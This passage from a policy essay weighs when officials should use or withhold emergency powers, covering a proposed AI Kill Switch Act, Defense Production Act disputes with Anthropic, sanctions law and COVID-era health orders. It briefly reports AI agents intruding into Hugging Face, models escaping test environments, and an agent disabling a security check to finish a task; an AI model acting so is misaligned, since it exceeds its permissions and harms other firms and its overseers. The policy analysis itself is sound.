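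The bill fits the June case poorly too. Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors, clearly pursued a goal of its own or caused any known harm. The bill also applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. Read literally, that test would exempt a new frontier model until at least the year after its release, although the department could change the definition by rule.

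Lieu and Moran nevertheless presented the bill as an answer to both incidents. They said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) that Commerce had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" in June.

The loss-of-control trigger is very broad for models already on the market. It requires no harm, and the bill's examples include a model that changes a safety restriction without authorisation. An agent that turned off a security check to finish a coding task might qualify. Officials could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but they would have to decide which of many minor failures deserved an emergency order.

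Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If that period had started with OpenAI's alert on 19 July, the company could have waited until 3 August to report it, more than two weeks after the intrusion ended. A shutdown power would help little in a fast-moving crisis if officials learned about incidents so late.

Critics also worried that the Trump administration, already in a dispute with Anthropic, could use shutdown orders as a political weapon, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*. Foreign governments feared an American "kill switch" over the models they relied on. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told US diplomats to play down those fears, and a shutdown law would make that harder.

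### Whether incidents lead legislators to grant powers

A frightening incident might lead legislators to grant new powers instead of restricting old ones, contrary to the backlash premise. If so, an official risks less by acting early, because the alarm that justifies an order would also help protect the official's power to issue it.

The draft of the Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, although The Next Web calls the OpenAI incident the bill's trigger. Reuters reported that Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had also proposed testing by the National Security Agency before OpenAI's disclosure. News of the intrusion therefore cannot have prompted either proposal, though it strengthened the case for both.

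The June order is a more plausible influence on Lieu's bill, since the sponsors complained about the order's legal basis. If it did prompt the bill, using an emergency power led to a proposal for a firmer one, which is the opposite of what the backlash premise predicts.

Proposing a law is still much easier than passing one. In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. He had gained influence when House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, shortly before. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that AI legislation would have to survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports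 that a separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to pause advanced AI has not moved since it went to committee in September.

Lieu's office cites polling in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. Letting an official order a shutdown is more contentious, so the figure may overstate support for that emergency power.

California offers better evidence because the same governor changed his position. Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that he revived the idea in September 2026 amid alarm over rogue AI incidents. He convened experts and asked them, among other things, how companies and the state could ensure that dangerous models could be shut down.

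The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would give the state new powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Newsom's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

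Newsom may have had other reasons to change his mind. AI models had become far more capable since 2024, public distrust of AI companies was growing, and he was attacking President Trump for leaving regulation to those companies. But his office cited the incidents as a reason for stronger powers.

California has not enacted the recommendations. On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week to help agencies prepare for bills that four lawmakers had drafted (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Legislation passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but the decision to call one will probably fall to Becerra.

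Congress could meanwhile reduce states' authority over AI. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas do not include shutdown orders, but a state with weaker reporting rules would have more trouble knowing when to issue one. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, outlined a version in November that would keep state laws offering more protection. Because the dispute is about which level of government should regulate AI, California could lose authority even if it never used an emergency power.

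Some writers want limits on emergency powers for their own sake. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that growing concern about AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to use these powers before any emergency occurs. The loss-of-control trigger in Lieu's bill lends some support to that warning, because it could make fairly common failures grounds for an emergency order. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urges Congress to start constraining executive emergency powers more generally.

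An official who wants to keep a shutdown power for a graver crisis might welcome some of these limits. If the power applies only in real emergencies, officials have fewer chances to misuse it, so legislators have fewer reasons to take it away.

Even if incidents make legislators more willing to grant emergency powers, those powers may come too late. More than four months after the intrusion, neither Congress nor California had enacted a shutdown power. An official who lost such a power could not rely on legislators to restore it during a crisis that lasted days.

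### Comparing July with June

The two cases are a poor test of acting against holding back, because so much else was different.

| | June: Fable 5 | July: Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm | None | A break-in at another company, with some private data taken |
| Main model involved | Available to the public | An internal research prototype |
| Danger at the time of disclosure or order | The bypass still worked | The attack had ended |
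| Developer's response | Anthropic disputed the need to withdraw the model | OpenAI deactivated the prototype itself |
| Customers affected by a shutdown | All users of the model | None, if the order covered only the prototype |
| Relations with the administration | Already in a dispute | OpenAI had recently limited a launch at the government's request |

The government acted against a company whose model had caused no known harm, but left OpenAI to deal with its models' intrusion into another firm itself. That would be reasonable if officials based their decisions on what an order could still prevent. It would also fit the critics' suspicion that a company's treatment depends on how well it gets on with the administration. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

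The comparison is even weaker evidence on whether holding back from using a power preserves it. The incidents became public less than six weeks apart, and the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act used both to argue for the bill. Legislators who wanted a clearer shutdown power in late July may have been reacting to the order against Anthropic, to OpenAI's loss of control over its agents, or to both.

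## Emergency laws that many officials share: defence production, supply-chain and sanctions powers

An official can save an emergency power only if other officials don't use it up. The June order came from a single department, since Commerce alone decides when to send an export-control letter. Many officials share other emergency laws. The president can invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), for example, and a 2012 executive order lets the heads of several departments invoke it too. If the defence secretary uses the act in a way that angers Congress, the officials who might need it in an AI crisis could also lose it, however careful they have been.

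### Why sharing a law weakens the case for restraint

Suppose ten officials each have one occasion a year to use the same law, and each use carries a 5 per cent chance that Congress will repeal it. The law has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving the year if all ten use it, and about 63 per cent if one holds back. A sole user could remove the whole 5 per cent risk by holding back, but one official among ten raises the law's chance of survival by only about three percentage points, and the benefit goes to whoever needs the law next, probably in another department.

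Real uses differ much more than this. One order that outrages legislators may do more damage than nine routine ones, so officials who are already careful achieve little by being more careful. The official behind the outrageous order could achieve a lot by holding back, but is the least likely to do so. Department heads answer to the president, who could stop the order but may be the one who wants it.

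Sharing a law also has an advantage, because the officials who use it tend to defend it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorisations of the DPA since 1950. Congress can also drop some parts of an act and keep others, as it did with the DPA in 1953, so one official's excess need not deprive every user of their powers. The danger is greater when officials rely on the same words in a statute, because a court that reads those words narrowly in one case usually narrows them for everyone.

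### How two administrations applied the DPA to AI

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the DPA to make AI companies report how they trained models, what their safety tests found and how they handled model weights. The order relied on Title VII of the act, which lets the government gather information from industry. It did not force anyone to build, sell or withdraw a model. Republicans still called it overreach, and the order was no longer in effect by early 2026.

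The order's critics removed that use of the power but left Title VII in place. The order may even have strengthened the government's position. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the order made it harder for a company to claim that the DPA does not cover AI at all, although that would not make every later demand lawful.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act far more coercively. He told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday or face an order under the act. Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. No AI incident prompted this contract dispute, but its outcome could have affected what officials could do after such an incident.

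Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which contains two powers. The first, which agencies use routinely, lets the government require a company to fill federal orders before anyone else's. The second lets the president force companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Apart from that, officials have barely used it in 70 years, according to research by the former military appeals judge James Baker that Rozenshtein cites. After so little use, nobody can be sure how far the power extends.

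Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands that Hegseth might have made. One was for the existing Claude model without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract. The government would say this was the same product on different terms, while Anthropic would say it had never sold such a product. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here.

The Pentagon could instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe the DPA lets them order products that a company does not normally make, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. The Commerce Department's rules let companies reject priority orders for items they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment,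 if courts treat a developer's training decisions as expression.

The same distinction would matter in an AI emergency. An official could order computing capacity for an investigation from a cloud company as an existing service, but ordering a developer to build a new safeguard would be closer to demanding retraining. If Hegseth had demanded retraining and lost in court, the ruling could have prevented an official with a much better reason from making a similar demand.

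A threat carries less legal risk than an order because it gives a court less to review, and it can work without an order being issued. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Rozenshtein suggests that legal uncertainty may have been part of the purpose. But even a threat can reduce political support for the act.

### The warning from Senators Warren and Kim

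Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, responded that Congress had passed the DPA for emergencies and national security, not to let officials extort American companies. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, they warned that using the act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus in support of a strong DPA", and that this would weaken the United States in its competition with China.

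Warren was well placed to judge that consensus because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for the act. Less than three months earlier, in the committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025), she had welcomed a renewal that she introduced with the Republican Tim Scott. But she and Kim were also trying to deter Hegseth, so they had reason to describe the consequences as starkly as possible.

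Their prediction was also conditional. After Hegseth's threat, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under different laws rather than issuing a DPA order. Later events can therefore show whether the threat damaged support for the DPA, but not what an order would have done.

### Support for the act after the threat

The House Financial Services Committee took up the DPA on 4 March, eight days after Hegseth's threat. Rep. Sam Liccardo, who later questioned the June order against Anthropic, proposed an amendment in response to the dispute. It would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. The committee rejected it 25 to 16 along party lines, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.

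The Republicans who opposed the amendment argued for protecting the act. Warren Davidson, the sponsor of the main bill, said the amendment was out of place in a law that usually had bipartisan support, and that Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI. French Hill, the committee's chairman, said the DPA should be about managing scarcity and that he was wary of undercutting all government authority. Both offered to keep working with Democrats on AI.

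The party-line vote does not clearly show the split that Warren and Kim had predicted, because the amendment dealt with blacklisting and would not have limited the compulsory powers that Hegseth had threatened to use. The committee also approved the main bill, the DPA Modernization Act, by 41 votes to none, so Democrats who had just lost on Liccardo's amendment were still willing to renew the act for five years. *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a page on the legislation-tracking site wtfvote.us, dates the 41–0 vote to 4 March as well. The Congressional Research Service puts it in April, probably because the committee filed its report on 15 April.

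The bill would narrow the government's power to compel companies while making it easier to fund them. It would restrict Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That would be a large change, because the president now needs only to consider an order "necessary or appropriate" for national defence, though some cases also require findings of scarcity. The bill would also raise the cap on unspent money in the DPA's fund from $750 million to $2 billion, and drop the requirement for an act of Congress before some larger projects.

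A further clause would stop the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year. He could extend that period by up to 180 days after telling Congress why. The clause already appears in a draft that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) stamped on 25 February, the day after Hegseth met Amodei. The draft rewrites much of the act, so work on it had almost certainly begun before the threat.

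The new conditions on Title I would do little to hinder an official in a real AI crisis, because the president could declare a national emergency the same day. They would be a greater obstacle in a case like Hegseth's, where the administration would have had to present a contract dispute as an emergency. But such limits prevent misuse only if presidents are selective about what they call an emergency.

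The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August. In June, House members had filed similar text with the House Rules Committee (2026) as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The DPA was due to expire on 30 September. One sentence in a stopgap spending law, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026), moved that date to 11 December and changed nothing else in the act. The Senate passed the spending law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. These votes are weak evidence of members' views on the DPA, because members were mainly voting to keep the government funded.

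After the act lapsed in autumn 2025, Congress was already renewing it for a few months at a time, well before Hegseth threatened to use it on Anthropic. The short extension is therefore not evidence of a backlash either.

If Congress misses the December deadline, agencies will lose some of their most useful powers. In an analysis of an earlier lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone said that agencies could not award new contracts with priority ratings or add ratings to existing ones, though they could arguably still place priority orders under some contracts that already had ratings. An official would struggle to get to the front of a cloud company's queue if the government had no already-rated contract with that company.

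### Other officials' use of the DPA

The Pentagon's threat was only one of the controversies around the act in 2026. In March, President Trump let Energy Secretary Chris Wright use it to offer companies fast-tracked financial incentives for energy production. He gave Interior Secretary Doug Burgum similar authority in September. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reported that Trump invoked the act in June in a memorandum to Hegseth about munitions and supply chains. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported that in October he formally found that shortfalls in energy production endangered national defence.

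Some of this spending was openly partisan. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes announcements in the weeks before the midterm elections. The administration gave $42 million to a gas pipeline that Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman in a close race, had supported. Vice President JD Vance announced help for a Texas oil refinery while campaigning for the state's Republican Senate candidate. The money came from $1 billion that Republicans had set aside in 2025 without written instructions on which projects to fund.

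Democratic presidents have stretched the act too. Biden used it to support clean energy, over objections from some members of Congress. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have used an ever-wider definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries.

Once Democrats take control of Congress in January, Warren will probably have more influence over the DPA's future. The energy projects alone may give her and her colleagues enough reason to cut the act back, and an AI official who had refused to use it for years could do almost nothing to prevent that. But most of the disputed money comes from Title III, so Congress could tighten the rules on subsidies without changing the compulsory powers in Title I.

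### The supply-chain-risk designation

When Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase out its products over six months. The Pentagon relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets it exclude suppliers from contracts for sensitive military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power. Section 4713 applies more readily to an American company because it covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", while Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

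Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

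The two rulings weaken one of the government's powers and arguably strengthen another. Every AI developer can influence its own models, so the appeals court's reasoning could support a designation against almost any developer. That might help an official who needed to remove a compromised model from government systems quickly. The California ruling would be a smaller obstacle there, because a genuine security failure would give the official a reason unrelated to the company's opinions. Neither statute would let the official stop the public from using the model.

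Liccardo's failed amendment was meant to restrict such blacklisting, and the committee voted on it before either court had ruled. If the full appeals court sides with the government, companies will have more reason to ask Congress for a change. If it sides with Anthropic, every agency that relies on the 2018 law could lose the broad reading of it, including those that had no part in the dispute.

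Blacklisting by the Pentagon could also make developers less willing to share their models and disclose safety problems to the Commerce Department's AI testers. Critics saw the same risk in the June order.

### Sanctions law and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the president can freeze foreign property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department uses the act against terrorists, drug traffickers and hostile governments, and the Commerce Department uses it to restrict foreign technology.

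In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He imposed them on Canada, Mexico and China, citing drug trafficking and migration, and then on most other countries, citing trade deficits. The act lets the president "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs.

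Chief Justice John Roberts counted the power's long disuse against the government, reasoning that if IEEPA really contained such a large power, some president would probably have used it in the previous half-century. By that reasoning, leaving a legally doubtful power unused can weaken the government's later claim to it, which is an argument against holding it back.

The ruling ended the use of IEEPA for tariffs and left the rest of the law in place, much as Congress had removed some parts of the DPA in 1953 and kept others. The president can still freeze assets, block transactions and stop all trade with a country. He can also impose tariffs under other laws, and on the day of the decision Trump announced a temporary global tariff under a 1974 trade act. Treasury officials, who share IEEPA but had not caused the dispute over tariffs, kept their power to impose sanctions.

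Most IEEPA measures on AI and computing are also safe from this ruling, because they restrict transactions rather than tax them. They include a 2023 order limiting American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum computing, and a 2024 proposal that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models. Export controls like those in the June order rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the Court's reading of IEEPA does not apply to them directly.

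The ruling could still affect AI measures through the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress and was invoked by an Anthropic customer against the June order. Rozenshtein expects it to make judges more sceptical of using the DPA to force a company to create a new product. But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine in the tariff case. The other three reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute, so a challenger to an AI order cannot assume that a majority would apply the doctrine.

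IEEPA has two other weaknesses as an AI emergency power. It covers transactions with a foreign interest, so it is easier to use against a Chinese model than against one that has escaped from an American developer. It also exempts the exchange of information and informational materials. In 2020 federal courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's answers, or even its weights, are informational material too.

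An overambitious use of IEEPA against TikTok had exposed a gap in the law, which Congress filled in 2024 with a statute that specifically allowed a ban unless the app's owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025. Congress took almost four years to fill the gap, which would be far too long for an official who discovers a similar one during an AI crisis.

The tariff ruling did little to make officials more cautious in the short term. Four days later, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. A ruling against one department for stretching an emergency law may give another department little reason to hold back, especially if it is using a different statute.

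### Proposals to limit presidential emergencies

The president must declare a national emergency to use IEEPA, and the DPA Modernization Act would make such a declaration one of the main ways to invoke Title I. Changes to the rules for declaring and ending emergencies could therefore affect several departments at once. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency alone and renew it every year. Congress can pass a resolution to end it, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

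In November 2026, after the tariff ruling and the year's other disputes, Somin and Braver proposed narrowing presidential emergency powers. Somin, a law professor, had helped bring one of the tariff cases. Some Republicans also support the idea. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced in 2019, would have ended most emergency declarations after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue them. It would have stopped presidents from keeping an emergency going with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

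A 30-day limit would leave officials free to act in the first hours of an AI crisis, when speed matters most. The order against Anthropic lasted only 18 days. In a longer crisis, officials would need majorities in both chambers while they were still responding, and a divided Congress might let a necessary measure expire. The prospect of a vote would also give officials a reason to keep their orders narrow and explain them publicly.

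Lee's 2019 bill exempted emergencies that rely on IEEPA, which protected existing sanctions but would also have exempted the tariffs. Legislators could avoid that problem by setting different rules for each power, such as letting sanctions continue for a year but requiring an early vote on any order that compels an American company to act. Treasury officials would then have less to fear from a misuse of the DPA, and an AI official who held back would be preserving a power that fewer colleagues could jeopardize by misusing it.

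## A county health officer who kept orders in reserve: San Mateo, December 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, county health officers in California could order businesses to close and residents to stay at home. The state had overlapping powers, but county officers could act first. On 4 December 2020, officers in five counties around San Francisco Bay announced early stay-at-home orders. Scott Morrow, the health officer of neighbouring San Mateo County, declined to issue one, although he had fully used the same power in March.

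### Why five counties acted early

On 3 December, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that the state would close most sectors in any region where fewer than 15 per cent of intensive-care beds were free. The Bay Area as a whole had not reached that point, but Alameda, Contra Costa, Marin, San Francisco and Santa Clara counties and the city of Berkeley decided to apply the state's rules. The orders banned gatherings between households, limited restaurants to takeaway and delivery, and closed hair salons, museums and cinemas, according to KQED's *5 Bay Area Counties Implement Strict New Stay-at-Home Orders Ahead of Schedule* (2020). Most took effect on 6 December, and all were due to last until 4 January.

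The officers' main reason was the delay between an order and its effect. In their joint statement, the City of Berkeley's *Not Waiting Until Local Hospitals Are Near Crisis to Act*, San Francisco's Tomás Aragón said waiting for the state's threshold would be too late because restrictions take several weeks to slow hospital admissions. The number of COVID-19 patients in Contra Costa's hospitals had doubled in about two weeks. Aragón also told reporters every hospital in California was under stress, so there was nowhere to send patients if the Bay Area ran out of beds.

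Sara Cody, Santa Clara's health officer, argued that acting quickly would save lives and shorten the closures. If she was right, an early order could use up less of the public's patience than a later one. Marin's Matthew Willis joined even though his county had fared better than some of its neighbours, because he expected its hospitals to be under pressure soon.

### Morrow's reasons for declining

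Morrow agreed that people should stay at home, but in San Mateo County Health's *December 7, 2020 Health Officer Statement* (2020), he listed fifteen reasons for not ordering them to, beginning with his view of his own authority. In March, when the virus was new, nobody had immunity and people were unaware of the danger, he had thought officials should use their power to the maximum, which he described as consistent with his long-held views about "the judicious use of power". He soon withdrew the orders that had shut down most of society and concentrated on gatherings, masks and distancing. Having legal authority, he wrote, "doesn't mean one has to use it", and he believed that residents held most of the power to control the pandemic.

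He also doubted that a new order would change what people did. He wrote that a strictly enforced order would certainly reduce transmission, but this one came "without any hint of enforcement" and looked like "style over substance". He expected people who had ignored ten months of advice to ignore an order too. Some neighbouring counties with stricter rules were now worse off than San Mateo, and cases across the Bay Area seemed to rise and fall together whatever individual health officers did.

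Morrow feared that the closures would cause job losses, hunger, despair and deaths from other causes, though he admitted that he had no scientific evidence for this. He thought the closures might push people to meet indoors, where the risk was higher, and make it harder for schools to open. He also objected to the measure that triggered the state's order, because hospitals had no standard way to count intensive-care capacity. San Mateo's hospitals believed they could handle a surge then, and many hospitals had not yet decided to cancel elective procedures.

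An order could change little and still do serious harm if businesses obeyed it and households didn't. Officials can easily see whether a restaurant is open, but not who has come to dinner at a private house. County of San Mateo (2020) attributed much of the spread to indoor social gatherings, and Morrow knew of no data showing that the businesses facing tighter restrictions were major sources. But he also reported in his statement that mobile-phone data showed a strong link between people's movements and the spread of the virus. This counts against his position, because closing businesses would probably have reduced movement.

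Morrow did not say that he feared a court or legislature would limit his powers, or that he was saving the public's patience for a worse wave. His arguments would have been just as strong if his powers could never have been limited. They support using a power sparingly when it is unlikely to work or when the decision properly belongs to the public. Preserving the power for later is a separate reason for restraint. County officials mentioned thinning patience and pandemic fatigue on 4 December, but they didn't describe an order as something to keep for later. With vaccines on the way, they also had less reason than in the spring to expect a worse wave.

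In his earlier decisions, too, Morrow judged each order on its expected effects. With the virus already spreading in the county, he wrote in his *March 10, 2020 Health Officer Statement* that bringing society to a halt "would cause us more harm than good". Six days later he backed the first shelter-in-place order. In San Mateo County Health's *May 4, 2020 Health Officer Statement*, he extended the order "reluctantly", but thought that early and aggressive action had probably spared the county the surges seen elsewhere. By August he was apologising to businesses that the state had closed, and he wrote in San Mateo County Health's *August 6, 2020 Health Officer Statement* that the state had given him no evidence of greater spread in those businesses than in the ones it left open. His reversal in March shows how quickly a judgement about expected effects can become out of date, which is a danger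 for any official who waits.

Other local officials disagreed with Morrow in December. County Supervisor David Canepa wanted San Mateo to follow its neighbours because the virus spread across county lines. Harbour Commissioner Sabrina Brennan worried that the looser rules would lead people to think San Mateo was safe, Wiley reported in *San Mateo Health Officer Says New Bay Area Restrictions*. Morrow's deputy, Curtis Chan, was less certain than Morrow. In an interview that Boone and Gee (2020) describe in *CA stay-at-home order*, Chan said the other counties were right to sound a loud alarm and that San Mateo's approach was not necessarily the best.

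### What the short difference can show

The state order covered San Mateo by 17 December because the region's free intensive-care capacity had fallen below 15 per cent, according to the County of San Mateo's *Here's what we know about the Regional Stay At Home Order* (2020). The county was therefore at most eleven days behind the first of its neighbours. Morrow had promised to support a state order if one came, and had said new data might lead him to act sooner.

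The region reached the threshold roughly when the state had projected, which supports the five officers' prediction that closures were coming anyway. It does not show whether their early orders worked. If restrictions take several weeks to affect hospitals, most patients in intensive care on 17 December had caught the virus before the early orders could have protected them.

Comparing the counties' later hospital figures or case counts could not settle whether Morrow or his colleagues made the better choice. By the time any benefit from the first eleven days appeared in hospital figures, all the counties were under the same state rules. California had also been under a limited stay-at-home order since 21 November, according to *Mental health symptoms of youth initiating psychiatric care at different phases*. People travelled between counties, so an order in San Francisco could have reduced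 infections in San Mateo, and infections in San Mateo could have spread back. Case counts might respond sooner than hospital figures, but they also depend on how many people get tested, and Aragón estimated that officials were missing six to ten infections for each one they found.

The state's threshold limited Morrow's risk. If he was wrong, an order would come within weeks even if he did nothing. An AI official with no other authority ready to step in would risk much more by waiting.

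### Officials who wanted to keep a measure available

Rochelle Walensky, director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), came closer to the preservation argument than any other serving official in February 2022, when cases were falling by about 40 per cent a week after the first omicron wave. At a briefing published by the White House (2022), she said the CDC wanted to "give people a break from things like mask-wearing" and then be able to "reach for them again" if conditions worsened. She was talking about public guidance rather than a legal power, and about relaxing a measure as the danger fell, but she still clearly expressed the idea that a pause can make people more willing to accept a measure later. British officials had debated public fatigue in March 2020, when they were deciding how soon to impose restrictions.

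Other officials kept stronger measures available without claiming that restraint would preserve them. When omicron reached New York in December 2021, Governor Kathy Hochul refused to order a lockdown because she said it would cause panic and vaccines had changed the situation. She added that she could deploy all the tools "with a word", according to Route Fifty's *Amid Omicron Uncertainty, States Resist New Mandates* (2021). She did use a narrower emergency order, which made hospitals stop elective surgery once they were 90 per cent full. In Alabama, health officer Karen Landers argued that mandates were less effective because some people did not comply. Nirav Shah, who ran Maine's public health agency, doubted that departments still had enough staff to enforce them. Landers's and Shah's reasons are much closer to Morrow's than to Walensky's.

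New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, wanted to protect his future authority by continuing to use it. According to West Side Spirit's *Ending Mask Mandates*, he argued that dropping the vaccine mandate would weaken the city's position if a dangerous new variant appeared, because "people are not going to take us seriously". Walensky and Adams both cared about future compliance but drew opposite conclusions about how to keep it, and neither offered evidence of how people would respond next time.

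### Philadelphia's four-day mask mandate

In April 2022, Philadelphia became the first major American city to bring back an indoor mask mandate. Under conditions it had published in February, the city would require masks again if it met at least two of three thresholds: more than 100 new cases a day, more than 50 COVID-19 patients in hospital, or a rise in cases of over 50 per cent in ten days. Health Commissioner Cheryl Bettigole announced the mandate on 11 April, and it took effect on 18 April.

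Bettigole wanted to get ahead of a possible wave. She said that earlier rises in infections had led to hospital admissions, then deaths, so if she waited, it would be too late for many residents. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia messed up the mask mandate* (2022), she accepted that she might be wrong and that people could be laughing at her within two weeks, but thought the chance of saving lives was worth it.

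Leana Wen, a former health commissioner of Baltimore, argued explicitly for saving the measure so that people would comply when it was needed more. In KZYX's *Why Philadelphia is bringing back its mask mandate* (2022), an interview from the day the mandate began, she called government mandates a last resort. She said a future variant might evade immunity and fill the hospitals, and she feared that officials who kept declaring a crisis would be "crying wolf" and that people would stop listening. But Wen was an outside critic by then, and she also doubted that mask mandates reduced transmission much across a population. She would have had reason to oppose this one even if it had no effect on compliance with the next.

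The Board of Health voted to end the mandate on 21 April, and the city lifted it the following day. Bettigole pointed to a fall in hospital patients from 82 on 17 April to 65 on 21 April. In WHYY's *Philly ends mask mandate, days after reinstating it* (2022), she argued that the mandate was too recent to explain the fall and that the warning a week earlier had made people more careful. Mayor Jim Kenney gave politics and logistics as reasons, Vadala (2022) reported in *Why Philly nixed its mask mandate*. Several businesses and residents had also sued, and the board discussed the lawsuit in private before voting. Bettigole said the suit played no part in the decision, NBC10 Philadelphia reported in *Philly Ends Indoor Mask Mandate, Scraps Tiered COVID Response System*.

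Experts disagreed about how the reversal would affect the department's authority. Stuart Shapiro, a former Philadelphia health commissioner, said it took away confidence in science-based criteria and thought it was too early to declare success, because hospital admissions had historically risen two to four weeks after cases. Georges Benjamin, director of the American Public Health Association, thought the department could keep people's trust if it fully explained the change. He warned that otherwise nobody would follow its advice the next time it really wanted people to wear masks. Bettigole replied that she had promised to reconsider if hospitalisations did not rise, and had kept that promise. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why some health experts worry that Philly’s switch on masks may backfire* (2022) reports these exchanges, which took place within a day or so of the reversal and so offer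 predictions about compliance, not evidence of it.

The city kept its legal power but dropped its automatic triggers. Bettigole planned to rely on recommendations and warnings, though she did not rule out another mandate in a very severe wave, according to PhillyVoice's *Philly rescinds COVID-19 indoor face mask requirement* (2022). If the April warning worked partly because people knew a mandate would follow, later warnings may have been less persuasive.

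Wilkinson and colleagues recommend agreeing on triggers before an emergency, but Philadelphia's experience shows that this may not be enough. Bettigole said the city had designed its system with business leaders so that everyone would be "already on board" if it had to act, and admitted that this "clearly has not worked". In WHYY's *As Philly brings back masks, is its COVID response system too sensitive?*, published before the mandate took effect, epidemiologist Michael Levy argued that automatic systems prevent officials from using their judgement and can trap them. Health management professor Jennifer Kolker replied that people distrusted decisions made behind closed doors and that clear criteria helped to build trust. The same dispute would arise over a rule that automatically restricted an AI model once it reached a certain test score.

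### Los Angeles County and the higher threshold for mandates

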